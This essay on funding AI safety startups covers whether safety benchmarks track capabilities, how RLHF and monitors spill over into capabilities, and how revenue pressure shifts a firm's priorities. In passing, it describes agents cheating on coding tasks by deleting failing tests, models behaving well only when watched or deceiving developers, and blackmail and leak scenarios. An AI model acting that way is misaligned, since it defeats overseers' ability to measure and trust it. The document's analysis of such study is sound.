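In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first large attempt to separate safety from capabilities by measurement. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which are standard tests of areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the results on a common scale and combined them into one capabilities score per model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated strong models from weak ones. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results.

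They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the ranking by capabilities. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
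|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around safeguards | HarmBench | −31% |
| Not seeking power in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −46% |
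| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely correlated with capabilities. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capabilities progress as safety progress. They name grant applications as one cause, because researchers can frame their work to appeal to grantmakers, but they did not measure how often applicants do this.

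Small differences in a test can determine whether it measures safety or capabilities. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, and unambiguous ones, where the passage gives the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37 percent with capabilities, while scores on the unambiguous ones, which mostly test reading, had a correlation of 77 percent. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on the unambiguous questions as a measure of safety.

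The high correlations make it easy for a startup that builds on other companies' models to look productive. It can switch to the latest model and report the higher TruthfulQA score to its donor, although the model's developer was responsible for the improvement.

### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly confirmed this with 53 models and a larger set of benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capabilities benchmarks than to others of their own kind, although the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

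Desai and colleagues also checked individual benchmarks by comparing how each ranks models with the rankings from benchmarks that have the same label and from those that have a different one. The rankings from BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. The rankings from OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusals, were clearly closer to those from benchmarks with the same label.

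Results for AI agents are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with better scores on two knowledge tests completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But knowledge scores had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers added newer models, these two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety by developer. So more capable models aren't reliably safer, and a benchmark's correlation with capabilities may change as new models appear.

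A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, either. In the same study, the safest model on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models compared. The test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 may look less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 is able to help design weapons.

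The choice of scoring method matters too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 open models on every combination of questions and scoring method from five popular benchmarks. For one set of questions, the original method rated 97 percent of the answers unsafe, while another benchmark's method rated about 12 percent of the same answers unsafe. The best and worst models kept roughly the same rank whatever the method, but those in the middle changed rank. Models adapted for fields such as finance and medicine, which a startup might sell, were the least stable. A startup that can choose its scoring method after seeing the results could therefore report a large safety gain without changing its product.

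### Why a correlation doesn't settle the matter

Ren and colleagues compared different models, but a donor wants to know what a particular project did. Suppose a startup develops a training method that raises a model's TruthfulQA score from 50 to 60 percent and leaves its mathematics and coding scores unchanged. Across models, TruthfulQA scores correlate highly with capabilities, but the donor can't infer from this whether the method improved truthfulness separately from capabilities.

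Successful safety work can also produce a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities. In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the study, a reader pointed out that newer models are more capable but have also had more safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causation and depend on which models are compared. The post describes the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities, so that more capable models are automatically safer. Such a technique would raise a benchmark's correlation.

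Scores on some tests are also supposed to rise with capabilities. If a model-testing company checks whether new models can break into computer networks, stronger models will score higher, and the company's customers need to know that. The post excludes such diagnostic tests from its argument, which is about benchmarks that researchers try to score higher on.

The correlations are more useful for deciding whether a problem needs a subsidy. If ordinary progress is already improving truthfulness, developers may fix much of the problem without a donor's help, even if work on truthfulness is real safety work. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a donor has less reason to expect it to go away. But these trends can change. TruthfulQA scores were less closely correlated with scale among weaker models, and the post predicts that sycophancy could change in the same way.

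### What the subsidized work replaces

If people working on subsidized safety projects would otherwise have worked on capabilities, the subsidy may do some good that a count of safety projects misses. Energy research is a comparable case, with alternative energy corresponding to safety and fossil fuels to capabilities.

In a draft paper, *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Newell (2009) studied 31 companies that held both alternative-energy patents and many others. Each additional alternative-energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of another kind, although this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. They found no such effect among car makers. They suggested that the energy companies might have been short of research money, but in the published version, Popp and Newell (2012) concluded instead that the companies had moved their effort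 to whatever research had become more profitable.

Popp and Newell sorted the patents of 12 oil refiners by technology to see what the companies had given up. In years when alternative energy made up a larger share of these patents, refining made up a smaller one, with a correlation of −0.70. The correlation between the shares for alternative energy and drilling was −0.65 from 1973 to 1987. This is weak evidence that one kind of research displaced another, because when one share rises, others have to fall, and the numbers of patents tended to rise and fall together. Popp argues, in a summary of the research with the same title, that if clean research does displace research on fossil fuels, policymakers should welcome it.

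The same would be true of AI. Suppose the firm in the first invented example had added the same $230,000 of safety work by moving engineers from capabilities work, and capabilities work had fallen by $100,000. If a dollar of capabilities work does as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good, the grant would have been worth $330,000 instead of doing slight harm.

Safety startups may show less of this displacement. The refiners had plenty of fossil-fuel research to cut, while a company that sells only safety tools has little capabilities work to give up. Popp and Newell left out specialized energy companies for much the same reason. The refiners were also responding to a change in what was profitable, whereas a single grant doesn't make customers any less willing to pay for capabilities. A startup may drop other safety work instead of capabilities work. Among the refiners, the share of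 pollution-control patents also tended to fall when alternative energy's share rose, though the link was weaker.

Displacement and relabelling also look the same in a company's accounts. If safety spending rises by $300,000 and product development spending falls by $300,000, engineers may have moved to safety work, or the company may have only reclassified their salaries. To tell which happened, the donor has to find out what the engineers worked on before and after the grant.

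### Tests a funder could apply

Marius Hobbhahn argued that some safety products can also make a profit. In response, a reader who was thinking of building safety monitors worried that the monitors might really be tools for making AI reliable enough to sell. The reader suggested asking whether the same product could have been built by the capabilities team of an AI company that cared about safety only as far as it affected profits.

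A monitor that stops a chatbot from promising refunds the company doesn't offer would probably fail this test. A method for detecting whether a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching is more likely to pass, at least until customers demand it. The test is good for finding work that the market would pay for anyway, but failing it doesn't make a project harmful. A company that cares only about profit would fix some real dangers, because accidents lose customers. A donor should also ask whether such a company *would* build the product, since it could build many things that it would never prioritize.

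If a startup claims to have made a system safer, the donor can ask it to test one fixed model with and without its method and report both safety and capabilities scores. Using the same model excludes any gain from switching to a newer one. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often abandoned this kind of rule once a benchmark became popular, so it is safer to put it in the grant agreement. The agreement should also name the scorer in advance and require a trivial baseline for comparison. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, Wang and colleagues found that answering "unsafe" every time scored higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

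The donor can also run the startup's benchmark on several generations of models that the startup didn't help develop. If scores improve steadily, the problem may be shrinking without the startup's help, and the donor could look for a problem that isn't.

These checks take time, but a safety funder has few companies to check. Chen and colleagues found that where relabelling is common, a programme like InnoCom can work better than a general tax credit, partly because the government can concentrate its audits on fewer firms. A fund that makes 11 grants can interview the engineers at every company before it pays and again a year later.

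## How safety work can make AI systems more capable

A startup can do real safety work and still make AI systems more capable. Other companies may use its methods in their own products or train models on its tests, and customers may buy more AI once it is more reliable. The full account above includes these effects outside the firm in C. The invented example put C at $0.05 million, but the real figure could be much larger. People in the field still argue about how large these effects were for one method that safety researchers at OpenAI helped to develop.

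### The dispute over human feedback

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word in text from the internet, which doesn't necessarily make a model do what its user asks. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, partly as a first step towards supervising much more capable systems.

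*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked answers to the same prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

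The smallest resulting model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the original GPT-3 had 175 billion, yet the contractors preferred the smaller model's answers. When the new model, InstructGPT, also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85 percent of the time. The last stage of its training took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

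InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. In tasks such as summarizing a text, it invented information about half as often as GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers. But when asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because the training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work against the charge that it sped up AI. He guesses that his own contribution from 2017 to 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He argues that other methods, such as imitating good answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. The work also gave researchers a basic method that worked, and he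 thinks they could hardly have studied the harder problems without it.

A critic in the discussion estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make the increase 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic thought this extra investment would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment, and that ChatGPT might also have set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

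These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only part of it. Christiano attributes more of its success to a free and convenient chat window, and to a public that hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. Some evidence counts against his view that imitation would have done nearly as well as RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only by imitation about 73 percent of the time. Another comment cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly that the commenter called it "economically unviable". Microsoft seemed to have trained Sydney without RLHF, but that was an outsider's guess.

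Another critic argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have done it anyway, or did harm. Christiano replied that doing something earlier also matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He expected that John Schulman's team, which he believes built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him.

This argument applies to the safety benefits as well as the capability gains. If developers would have found a method a year later without the grant, the grant adds a year of the method's safety benefits and a year of its capability gains. It would be inconsistent for a donor to credit the grant with all the safety benefits and dismiss the capability gains as inevitable.

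### When a test becomes training

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task and receives a score, called a reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. A developer can therefore use any task that a computer can grade as a benchmark, by only recording the score, or as a training environment, by using the score as a reward.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, explain how this works for software. SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark, is built from changes that programmers made to real projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each change must come with tests that check whether it works. An automated system recreates the project as it was before the change and runs the tests. It keeps the change as a task only if at least one test fails at first, all the failing tests pass once the change is added, and no test that passed before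 now fails. About 450,000 changes yielded 21,336 usable tasks.

An AI agent then gets the broken project and a description of the problem, and the tests check its repair. The percentage of tasks it solves is a benchmark result. A developer can also use the tasks for training, by letting the agent attempt each one many times and reinforcing the successful attempts. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

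A safety startup could build a very similar test to find out whether agents cheat, for instance by deleting a test they can't pass. Suppose an agent attempts 100 of these tasks. It repairs the program properly in 50, cheats in ten and simply fails in the other 40. A developer then uses the tasks for training, with a reward for each proper repair, and both kinds of failure fall by half:

| | Before training | After training |
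|---|---|---|
| Proper repairs | 50 | 75 |
| Cheating | 10 | 5 |
| Simple failures | 40 | 20 |

The agent cheats less, but 20 of the 25 additional repairs come from greater skill. If the developer instead rewarded the agent whenever the tests passed, the agent might learn to cheat more. An agent rewarded only for not cheating could get a perfect score by doing nothing.

Tests for dangerous abilities are a more serious case. If a startup builds a simulated company network to measure how well models can hack, a developer that trains a model on that network will make the model better at hacking.

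How much a startup's tests add to capabilities depends on what developers already have. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell training environments. A copy of a website for agents to practise on often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A few hundred ordinary coding tasks from a safety startup would add little, because developers can extract tens of thousands from public code. Unusual tasks may add more. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed startups just for their private code, which can be turned into new environments.

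A donor could require the startup to forbid customers from training on its tests, but a breach would be hard to detect. If a test measures cheating, the donor may even want developers to train on it. The startup would then have to keep some tasks secret, because a model's score on tasks it has trained on is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

### Reliability, sales and investment

Safety products can also speed up AI by making people more willing to use it. Suppose a company could give an AI agent 10,000 tasks a year. Each task would save $100 of staff time and cost $20 in fees to the model's developer. But one task in 50 would go wrong and cause $5,000 of damage, an average of $100 per task, so the company doesn't use the agent.

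A startup now offers a monitor that costs $5 per task and prevents four-fifths of the damage. The average loss falls to $20 per task, so the company gains about $55 on each and gives the agent all 10,000 tasks. The startup earns $50,000 a year and the model's developer earns $200,000. The monitor cuts the failure rate by 80 percent, but the number of harmful failures rises from zero to 40 because the company would not have used the agent without it.

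Marius Hobbhahn addressed this concern in the discussion of *The case for AGI safety products*, since Apollo Research was about to sell monitors for coding agents. He agreed that good monitors could make commercial AI more useful, because safety problems were holding back some applications. But he thought they were very unlikely to advance the most capable models, because hundreds of people at the frontier developers work on that full-time and a monitor built for another purpose would probably not beat their methods. He also saw little harm in helping programmers at other companies work faster.

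This is a good answer to the worry that developers will copy a monitor's techniques, but it is less convincing on the worry that monitors will bring developers more money. The reader he was answering replied that good monitors would make large models more profitable to develop and give investors less reason to fear a bubble. In the invented example, the developer earns four times as much as the startup without copying anything. One customer's $200,000 makes no difference to a frontier developer, but a monitor that made agents acceptable to banks and hospitals everywhere might make one.

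Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument about artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Nielsen calls most technical alignment work "market-supplied safety", because customers, governments and the media want AI that behaves well and companies profit from providing it. His main example is RLHF, which he thinks helped start a very well-funded race by making ChatGPT polite enough to succeed. He says alignment work reduces some risks in the short term but also brings forward systems that could help people make weapons capable of killing most of humanity. Even perfect control by a model's owner wouldn't prevent this, because armies and criminals could adapt the same techniques for their own purposes.

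Unreliability can slow AI down because customers delay buying systems that make obvious mistakes, and embarrassing failures give the public and governments a reason to demand caution. If safety startups remove those failures, they also weaken these pressures.

Christiano thinks it is unwise to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax system so that taxes remain painful. He also expects much of the delay to disappear later, because people who underestimate how useful AI is will invest faster once they notice. He would rather the most advanced models cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because at $1 billion companies could still increase their spending very quickly. A commenter objected that people could also use the extra time to decide not to rush. So the value of the delay depends partly on whether governments and companies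 would use it.

The effect also depends on which failures disappear. A product that stops a chatbot from insulting customers removes a visible warning and may leave more dangerous faults in place. But a method that catches models deceiving their developers reveals failures that nobody had noticed, which could give people a reason to slow down. Neither Nielsen nor Christiano measures how much visible failures have slowed AI, so a donor can't put a reliable figure on this effect.

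### Knowledge that leaves the firm

Other companies can also learn from a startup without buying anything from it. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured this for the US Department of Energy's grants to small firms, the programme that Howell studied. Some states automatically add money to the federal grants that local firms win, so similar winners in different states receive different amounts. This helps to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the firms.

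For each patent that grant recipients produced, spillovers led other inventors to produce three more. About 60 percent of these additional patents were in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants targeted. A study of only the funded firms would miss three-quarters of the patents.

Researchers often trace how ideas spread by checking which patents cite which, but this misses people who use an idea without citing it. Myers and Lanahan instead compared the text of grants and patents to find technologies close to the funded work, according to a National Academies appendix. In an earlier draft, Lanahan and Myers reported that an additional patent in a chosen technology costs much more to produce than an additional patent of any kind. A donor who wants one particular kind of knowledge should therefore expect less of it per dollar than they would estimate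 from the total number of new inventions.

Publicly funded ideas may also spread unusually well. Dyevre (2024) found that publicly funded patents were more than twice as likely as private ones to rely on scientific publications. Patents in a wider range of fields cited the publicly funded patents, and small firms cited them disproportionately often.

An energy department normally welcomes an unexpected invention in another field, but a safety donor can't assume such an invention is welcome. If a startup publishes a way to find which parts of a model store false beliefs, one company may use it to detect deception and another to improve its model's answers about chemistry. Small AI companies might benefit most, since they have fewer researchers of their own. *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025) calls for more research on how grants to small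 firms affect what gets invented as well as who invents it.

The three-to-one ratio may not hold for AI safety. Software researchers often publish papers and code instead of patents, so their ideas could spread faster. But a startup that keeps its methods secret may have very little effect on other companies. SFF's preference for open licences makes both useful and harmful spillovers more likely.

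### The safety tax

The *safety tax*, also called the alignment tax, is the extra money, extra time or lost performance that comes with building a safe AI system instead of an unsafe one that does the same job. For example, InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the new training. They warned that companies might not adopt a safety method with a high tax.

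Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what the tax means for subsidies. In the model, developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If a developer uses P units of compute for performance and S units for safety, then

performance = B × P^β

safety = A × S^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B are the developer's productivity at each kind of work, and α and β describe how quickly the results grow with more compute. "Safety" here means the odds that the developer's system doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. θ is the safety tax. A more capable system is harder to make safe if θ is positive and easier if it is negative.

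A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone suffers a loss. Compute spent on safety makes a disaster less likely, but the developer could have used it to improve its chance of winning.

A subsidy in this model makes compute cheaper. If all the developers are alike, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β. The reason is easiest to see when a developer doubles both its performance compute and its safety compute. The extra safety compute multiplies safety by 2^α, but the better performance divides it by 2^(θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, a system that began with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster would change as follows:

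| Safety tax (θ) | Odds of avoiding disaster multiplied by | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.68 | 93.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 88.3% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 86.4% |

The developer in the last row has doubled its safety work but become more dangerous, so a donor who looked only at its safety budget would wrongly think the subsidy had succeeded.

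Subsidizing one developer has more complicated effects. A large enough subsidy puts it so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, which lets it use its cheap compute for safety. In the model, this can reduce the risk of disaster to almost nothing, but a smaller subsidy can raise the risk if the safety tax is high enough. Jensen and colleagues warn against judging moderate subsidies by what very large ones would achieve. No ordinary grant to a startup is large enough to put a frontier developer out of the race.

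In the model, a donor should often help the less careful developer instead of the more careful one. Suppose one developer fears a disaster more than its rival does. If the donor helps the careful developer, the rival falls behind and cuts its safety spending to catch up, perhaps by more than the careful developer can make up for. If the donor helps the less careful one, that developer feels less pressure to cut safety, and the careful developer still won't cut it much. But the donor should clearly favour the careful developer when that developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

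Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many different values, not by mathematical proof. The prize for winning is also fixed, so developers benefit from better performance only through a better chance of winning. The model is still a reason to be cautious about investing in a frontier developer because it seems somewhat more safety-minded than the others, as Anthropic's early backers may have done.

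Companies that sell tests or monitors are outside the race. They don't make compute cheaper, but they can reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of safety, which would correspond to a higher A or a lower θ. The developer could respond by becoming safer, or it could keep the same level of safety and move some of its safety compute to performance. In the second case, the startup would have indirectly supported capabilities work.

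### When safety work pays for itself

Some people argue that the safety tax can be negative. According to a comment on *The case for AGI safety products*, some alignment work makes AI more reliable and easier to control, and so more valuable to customers. This gives companies a commercial reason to invest in alignment, and as they grow they train more people and attract more money for the same kind of work.

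Jensen and colleagues also allow for this possibility. Their example is self-driving cars, because few people will buy one that isn't both capable and safe. In their model, cheaper compute always makes identical developers safer when θ is negative. InstructGPT is partial evidence that safety work can be worth its cost, because customers got a more useful model for a small amount of extra compute.

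A negative alignment tax would be very good for AI safety in general, but it weakens the case for a subsidy, because investors should be willing to finance work that pays for itself. It also means that safety work improves the product, which is the effect critics worry about. So the safety work that is easiest to sell may be the work where a grant adds the least and capability spillovers are largest.

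Hobbhahn answers that a profitable market can take years to appear. He thinks customers could be persuaded to pay for some safety products now, but that without founders who understand the risks, nobody would offer good ones for some time. If he is right, a grant could make such a product available a few years earlier, along with any increase in AI sales it causes.

Subsidies are easier to justify for work with a positive tax, because a developer that cares mainly about profit will avoid it. For example, developers would have little reason to use a method in their products that makes models slower but prevents them from hiding their intentions, so it would probably do less for capabilities. But they might not adopt it for safety either, unless a law required it or their own staff insisted. A donor who funds such a method may also have to fund work to reduce how much it slows models down.

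### What decides the net effect

Safety knowledge spreads as well as capabilities knowledge, so a large spillover isn't necessarily bad. Suppose each dollar of additional safety work inside a startup leads to $3 of additional work elsewhere, by rough analogy with the energy patents. Let *f* be the fraction of this outside work that is safety work, and assume that the rest is capabilities work. As before, *w* is the harm done by a dollar of capabilities work divided by the good done by a dollar of safety work. The total value of the startup's dollar is then

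1 + 3*f* − 3*w*(1 − *f*)

| Safety fraction of outside work (*f*) | w = 0.25 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.25 | −$2.00 | −$5.00 |
| 25% | $1.19 | −$0.50 | −$2.75 |
| 50% | $2.13 | $1.00 | −$0.50 |
| 75% | $3.06 | $2.50 | $1.75 |

If *w* is 0.25, the startup's work does some good even if all the outside work is on capabilities. For it to do good when *w* is 1, at least a third of the outside work has to be on safety, and when *w* is 2, about 56 percent does. Nobody knows what this fraction is for AI safety startups, but a donor can ask who is likely to use the results and for what.

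TamperSec's box, which deletes a key when someone interferes with a server, seems to offer little to a researcher who wants to build a smarter model. Its effects outside the company should therefore mostly be on security and enforcing agreements. A new way to train models to follow instructions, by contrast, can help every developer improve its products. Monitors fall between these extremes. Their techniques may do little for frontier research, as Hobbhahn says, but monitors could affect sales considerably.

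Christiano and Nielsen would give a donor different advice about the harder cases. Christiano doesn't think improving RLHF automatically counts as alignment work. He favours research on clear failures, such as a model that seems to have learned the right answer but doesn't give it, and on rare mistakes with very serious consequences. Nielsen would ask whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. A startup that trained frontier models to give the correct answers they have learned might satisfy Christiano, but by Nielsen's test it would mainly improve the companies' products.

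The startup can also influence *f* through what it releases. If it finds that a popular model cheats on a tenth of the startup's tasks, it can publish the result and enough examples for others to check it, while keeping most of the tasks private. Customers and regulators would learn about the danger, and developers would get fewer tasks to train on. But academics and smaller safety groups would also have fewer tasks to work with, which would reduce some of the safety spillovers.

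## How the need for revenue changes what a safety company works on

When a grant runs out, a startup has to do work that customers and investors will pay for. Its founders may care as much about AI risk as they did at the start but spend their time differently. This is one way a firm's safety share can fall from s₀ to s₁ in the accounting above.

### Rewarding the work that people can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores. The teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on encouraging curiosity, so the scores rise but the teaching may get worse.

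A safety startup can measure its sales exactly, but it can hardly measure how well it prevents rare disasters. Suppose its monitor for AI agents cuts a customer's chance of a disaster from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. After ten years, about 95 percent of customers with the monitor will have had no disaster, compared with about 90 percent of those without it. Researchers would have to follow about 4,700 customers with the monitor and 4,700 without it for a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. By contrast, a customer will notice within a week if a product halves the number of wrong prices its chatbot quotes, from 20 a day to 10.

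In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the payer benefits from both tasks but can reward only the measurable one. If the payer can measure sales work exactly, the best reward for an extra hour of it is

reward = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is what an hour of sales work is worth to the payer, and B₂ is what an hour of prevention is worth. The number of hours of prevention lost for each extra hour of sales work is *d*. Suppose the payer values an hour of sales work at $100 and an hour of prevention at $150:

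| What an extra hour of sales work does | Best reward for that hour |
|---|---|
| Takes a full hour from prevention | −$50 |
| Takes half an hour from prevention | $25 |
| Doesn't affect prevention | $100 |
| Adds 12 minutes of prevention | $130 |

In the first row, the payer should discourage sales work. The last row could apply to a company whose customers give it records of how AI agents fail, which make it easier to research how to prevent those failures.

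This payer sets the reward with both tasks in mind, but a startup's customers have no reason to. They would pay the same $100 in all four cases if the harm from less prevention fell mainly on other people. Investors can greatly increase the reward for sales. If they value a startup at ten times its annual revenue and the founders own 60 percent, an extra $100,000 of annual sales adds $600,000 to the value of the founders' shares.

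Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when a task is essential but nobody can measure it, the payer may do best to offer fixed pay and no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, even though delays are common. A builder offered a bonus could finish sooner by taking less care. Fixed pay still gets the work done because people will do some of it willingly. A researcher on a grant-funded salary is in much the same position, which favours nonprofits for research that nobody can yet evaluate. But the result assumes that people on fixed pay will divide their time as the payer wishes, which a researcher who would rather write conference papers may not do.

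Owning the company can make founders more careful. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this difference by pointing out that franchisees also own much of the outlet's long-term value, so they have a reason to look after it. The founders of a safety startup similarly have a reputation to protect. But they can't lose more than the company is worth, however much damage a disaster does, and they may have sold their shares before it happens.

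### Why payers might trust a nonprofit

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that people may prefer to deal with a nonprofit when they can't make sure they get what they paid for, because those who control a nonprofit can't pocket its profits. In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), Glaeser and Shleifer built a model in which even a completely selfish founder might choose to run a nonprofit for this reason.

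Suppose a founder sells safety tests and could later save $100,000 by testing less thoroughly, in ways a customer could never prove in court. Making the cuts would take effort she values at $60,000, and the tests would be worth $300,000 less to the customer. If she owns the company, she keeps the savings and comes out $40,000 ahead, so she makes the cuts. If she runs a nonprofit, she can spend the savings only on benefits such as better offices and longer holidays. If those are worth 50 cents on the dollar to her, she would get $50,000 of benefit for $60,000 of effort, so she keeps the tests thorough.

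Customers who expect the cuts will pay the company $300,000 less. Its owner therefore ends up $260,000 worse off than if customers could trust a promise to test thoroughly. The nonprofit's founder can make that promise credibly, but gets only half the benefit of any surplus. With these numbers, a founder does better with a nonprofit only if thorough testing would earn a surplus of less than $520,000. In the full model, too, founders are more likely to choose a nonprofit when profits are low and customers care a lot about quality that a contract can't guarantee.

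Glaeser and Shleifer also conclude that unrestricted donations would go to nonprofits even without tax advantages. A company's owner gains a full dollar from every dollar saved, with or without a donation, so the donation doesn't improve the work. In a nonprofit, the donation pays for some of the offices and holidays, which makes further savings less tempting. By this reasoning, an unrestricted grant to a safety startup would only make its owners richer. But the model leaves out companies that can't afford to do good work, and the studies of small, cash-poor firms described above give some reason to think that money can change what those firms do.

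Companies can also win trust through a good record. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extends the model to repeated dealings and finds that founders prefer a for-profit company where they can sustain a reputation. This finding applies to a testing company like Alice, whose customers can see which weaknesses it finds and decide whether to come back. It applies much less well to companies that protect against rare disasters, since even a useless monitor would have a clean record with about 90 percent of its customers after ten years.

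*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the idea that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy than for-profits, and argues that it is wrong to judge this by comparing how much their managers would personally gain from cheating. The head of a nonprofit may gain less from cutting corners, but may also gain less from doing the job well.

Public benefit corporations lack the restriction these theories rely on, because their shareholders can still take the profits. PBC status might show that the founders care about the purpose, but it is weak evidence if they give up nothing by adopting it. In the discussion of Hobbhahn's case for safety products, a founder of Fulcrum Research, a safety startup, reported that no early investor had seemed to care that the company was a PBC. This suggests that those investors did not expect the status to limit their returns.

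### What happened to lenders and hospitals

Microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, also began with a social mission and later attracted commercial investors. Banco Compartamos in Mexico lends to low-income women who run small businesses. In April 2007, insiders sold 30 percent of their holdings to the public, and the sale was oversubscribed 13 times. The bank was soon worth $1.6 billion, according to *Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2009).

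Cull and colleagues (2008) examined 346 leading microfinance institutions with nearly 18 million borrowers. Commercial microfinance banks made loans about four times as large, on average, as those of nonprofit lenders. This suggests that the banks served better-off customers, since poorer people usually borrow less. Women also made up a smaller share of the banks' borrowers. Borrowers repaid their loans at high rates, but the data suggested that profit-maximizing investors would have limited interest in most of the lenders that focused on women and the poorest customers.

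*Financial Performance and Outreach*, another study by the same economists, covers 124 lenders in 49 countries. Some earned profits while serving the poor, but lenders faced a trade-off between profit and serving the poorest. A safety startup could face a similar trade-off. It might make money from customers with fairly serious AI problems but find no one to pay for work on the worst ones.

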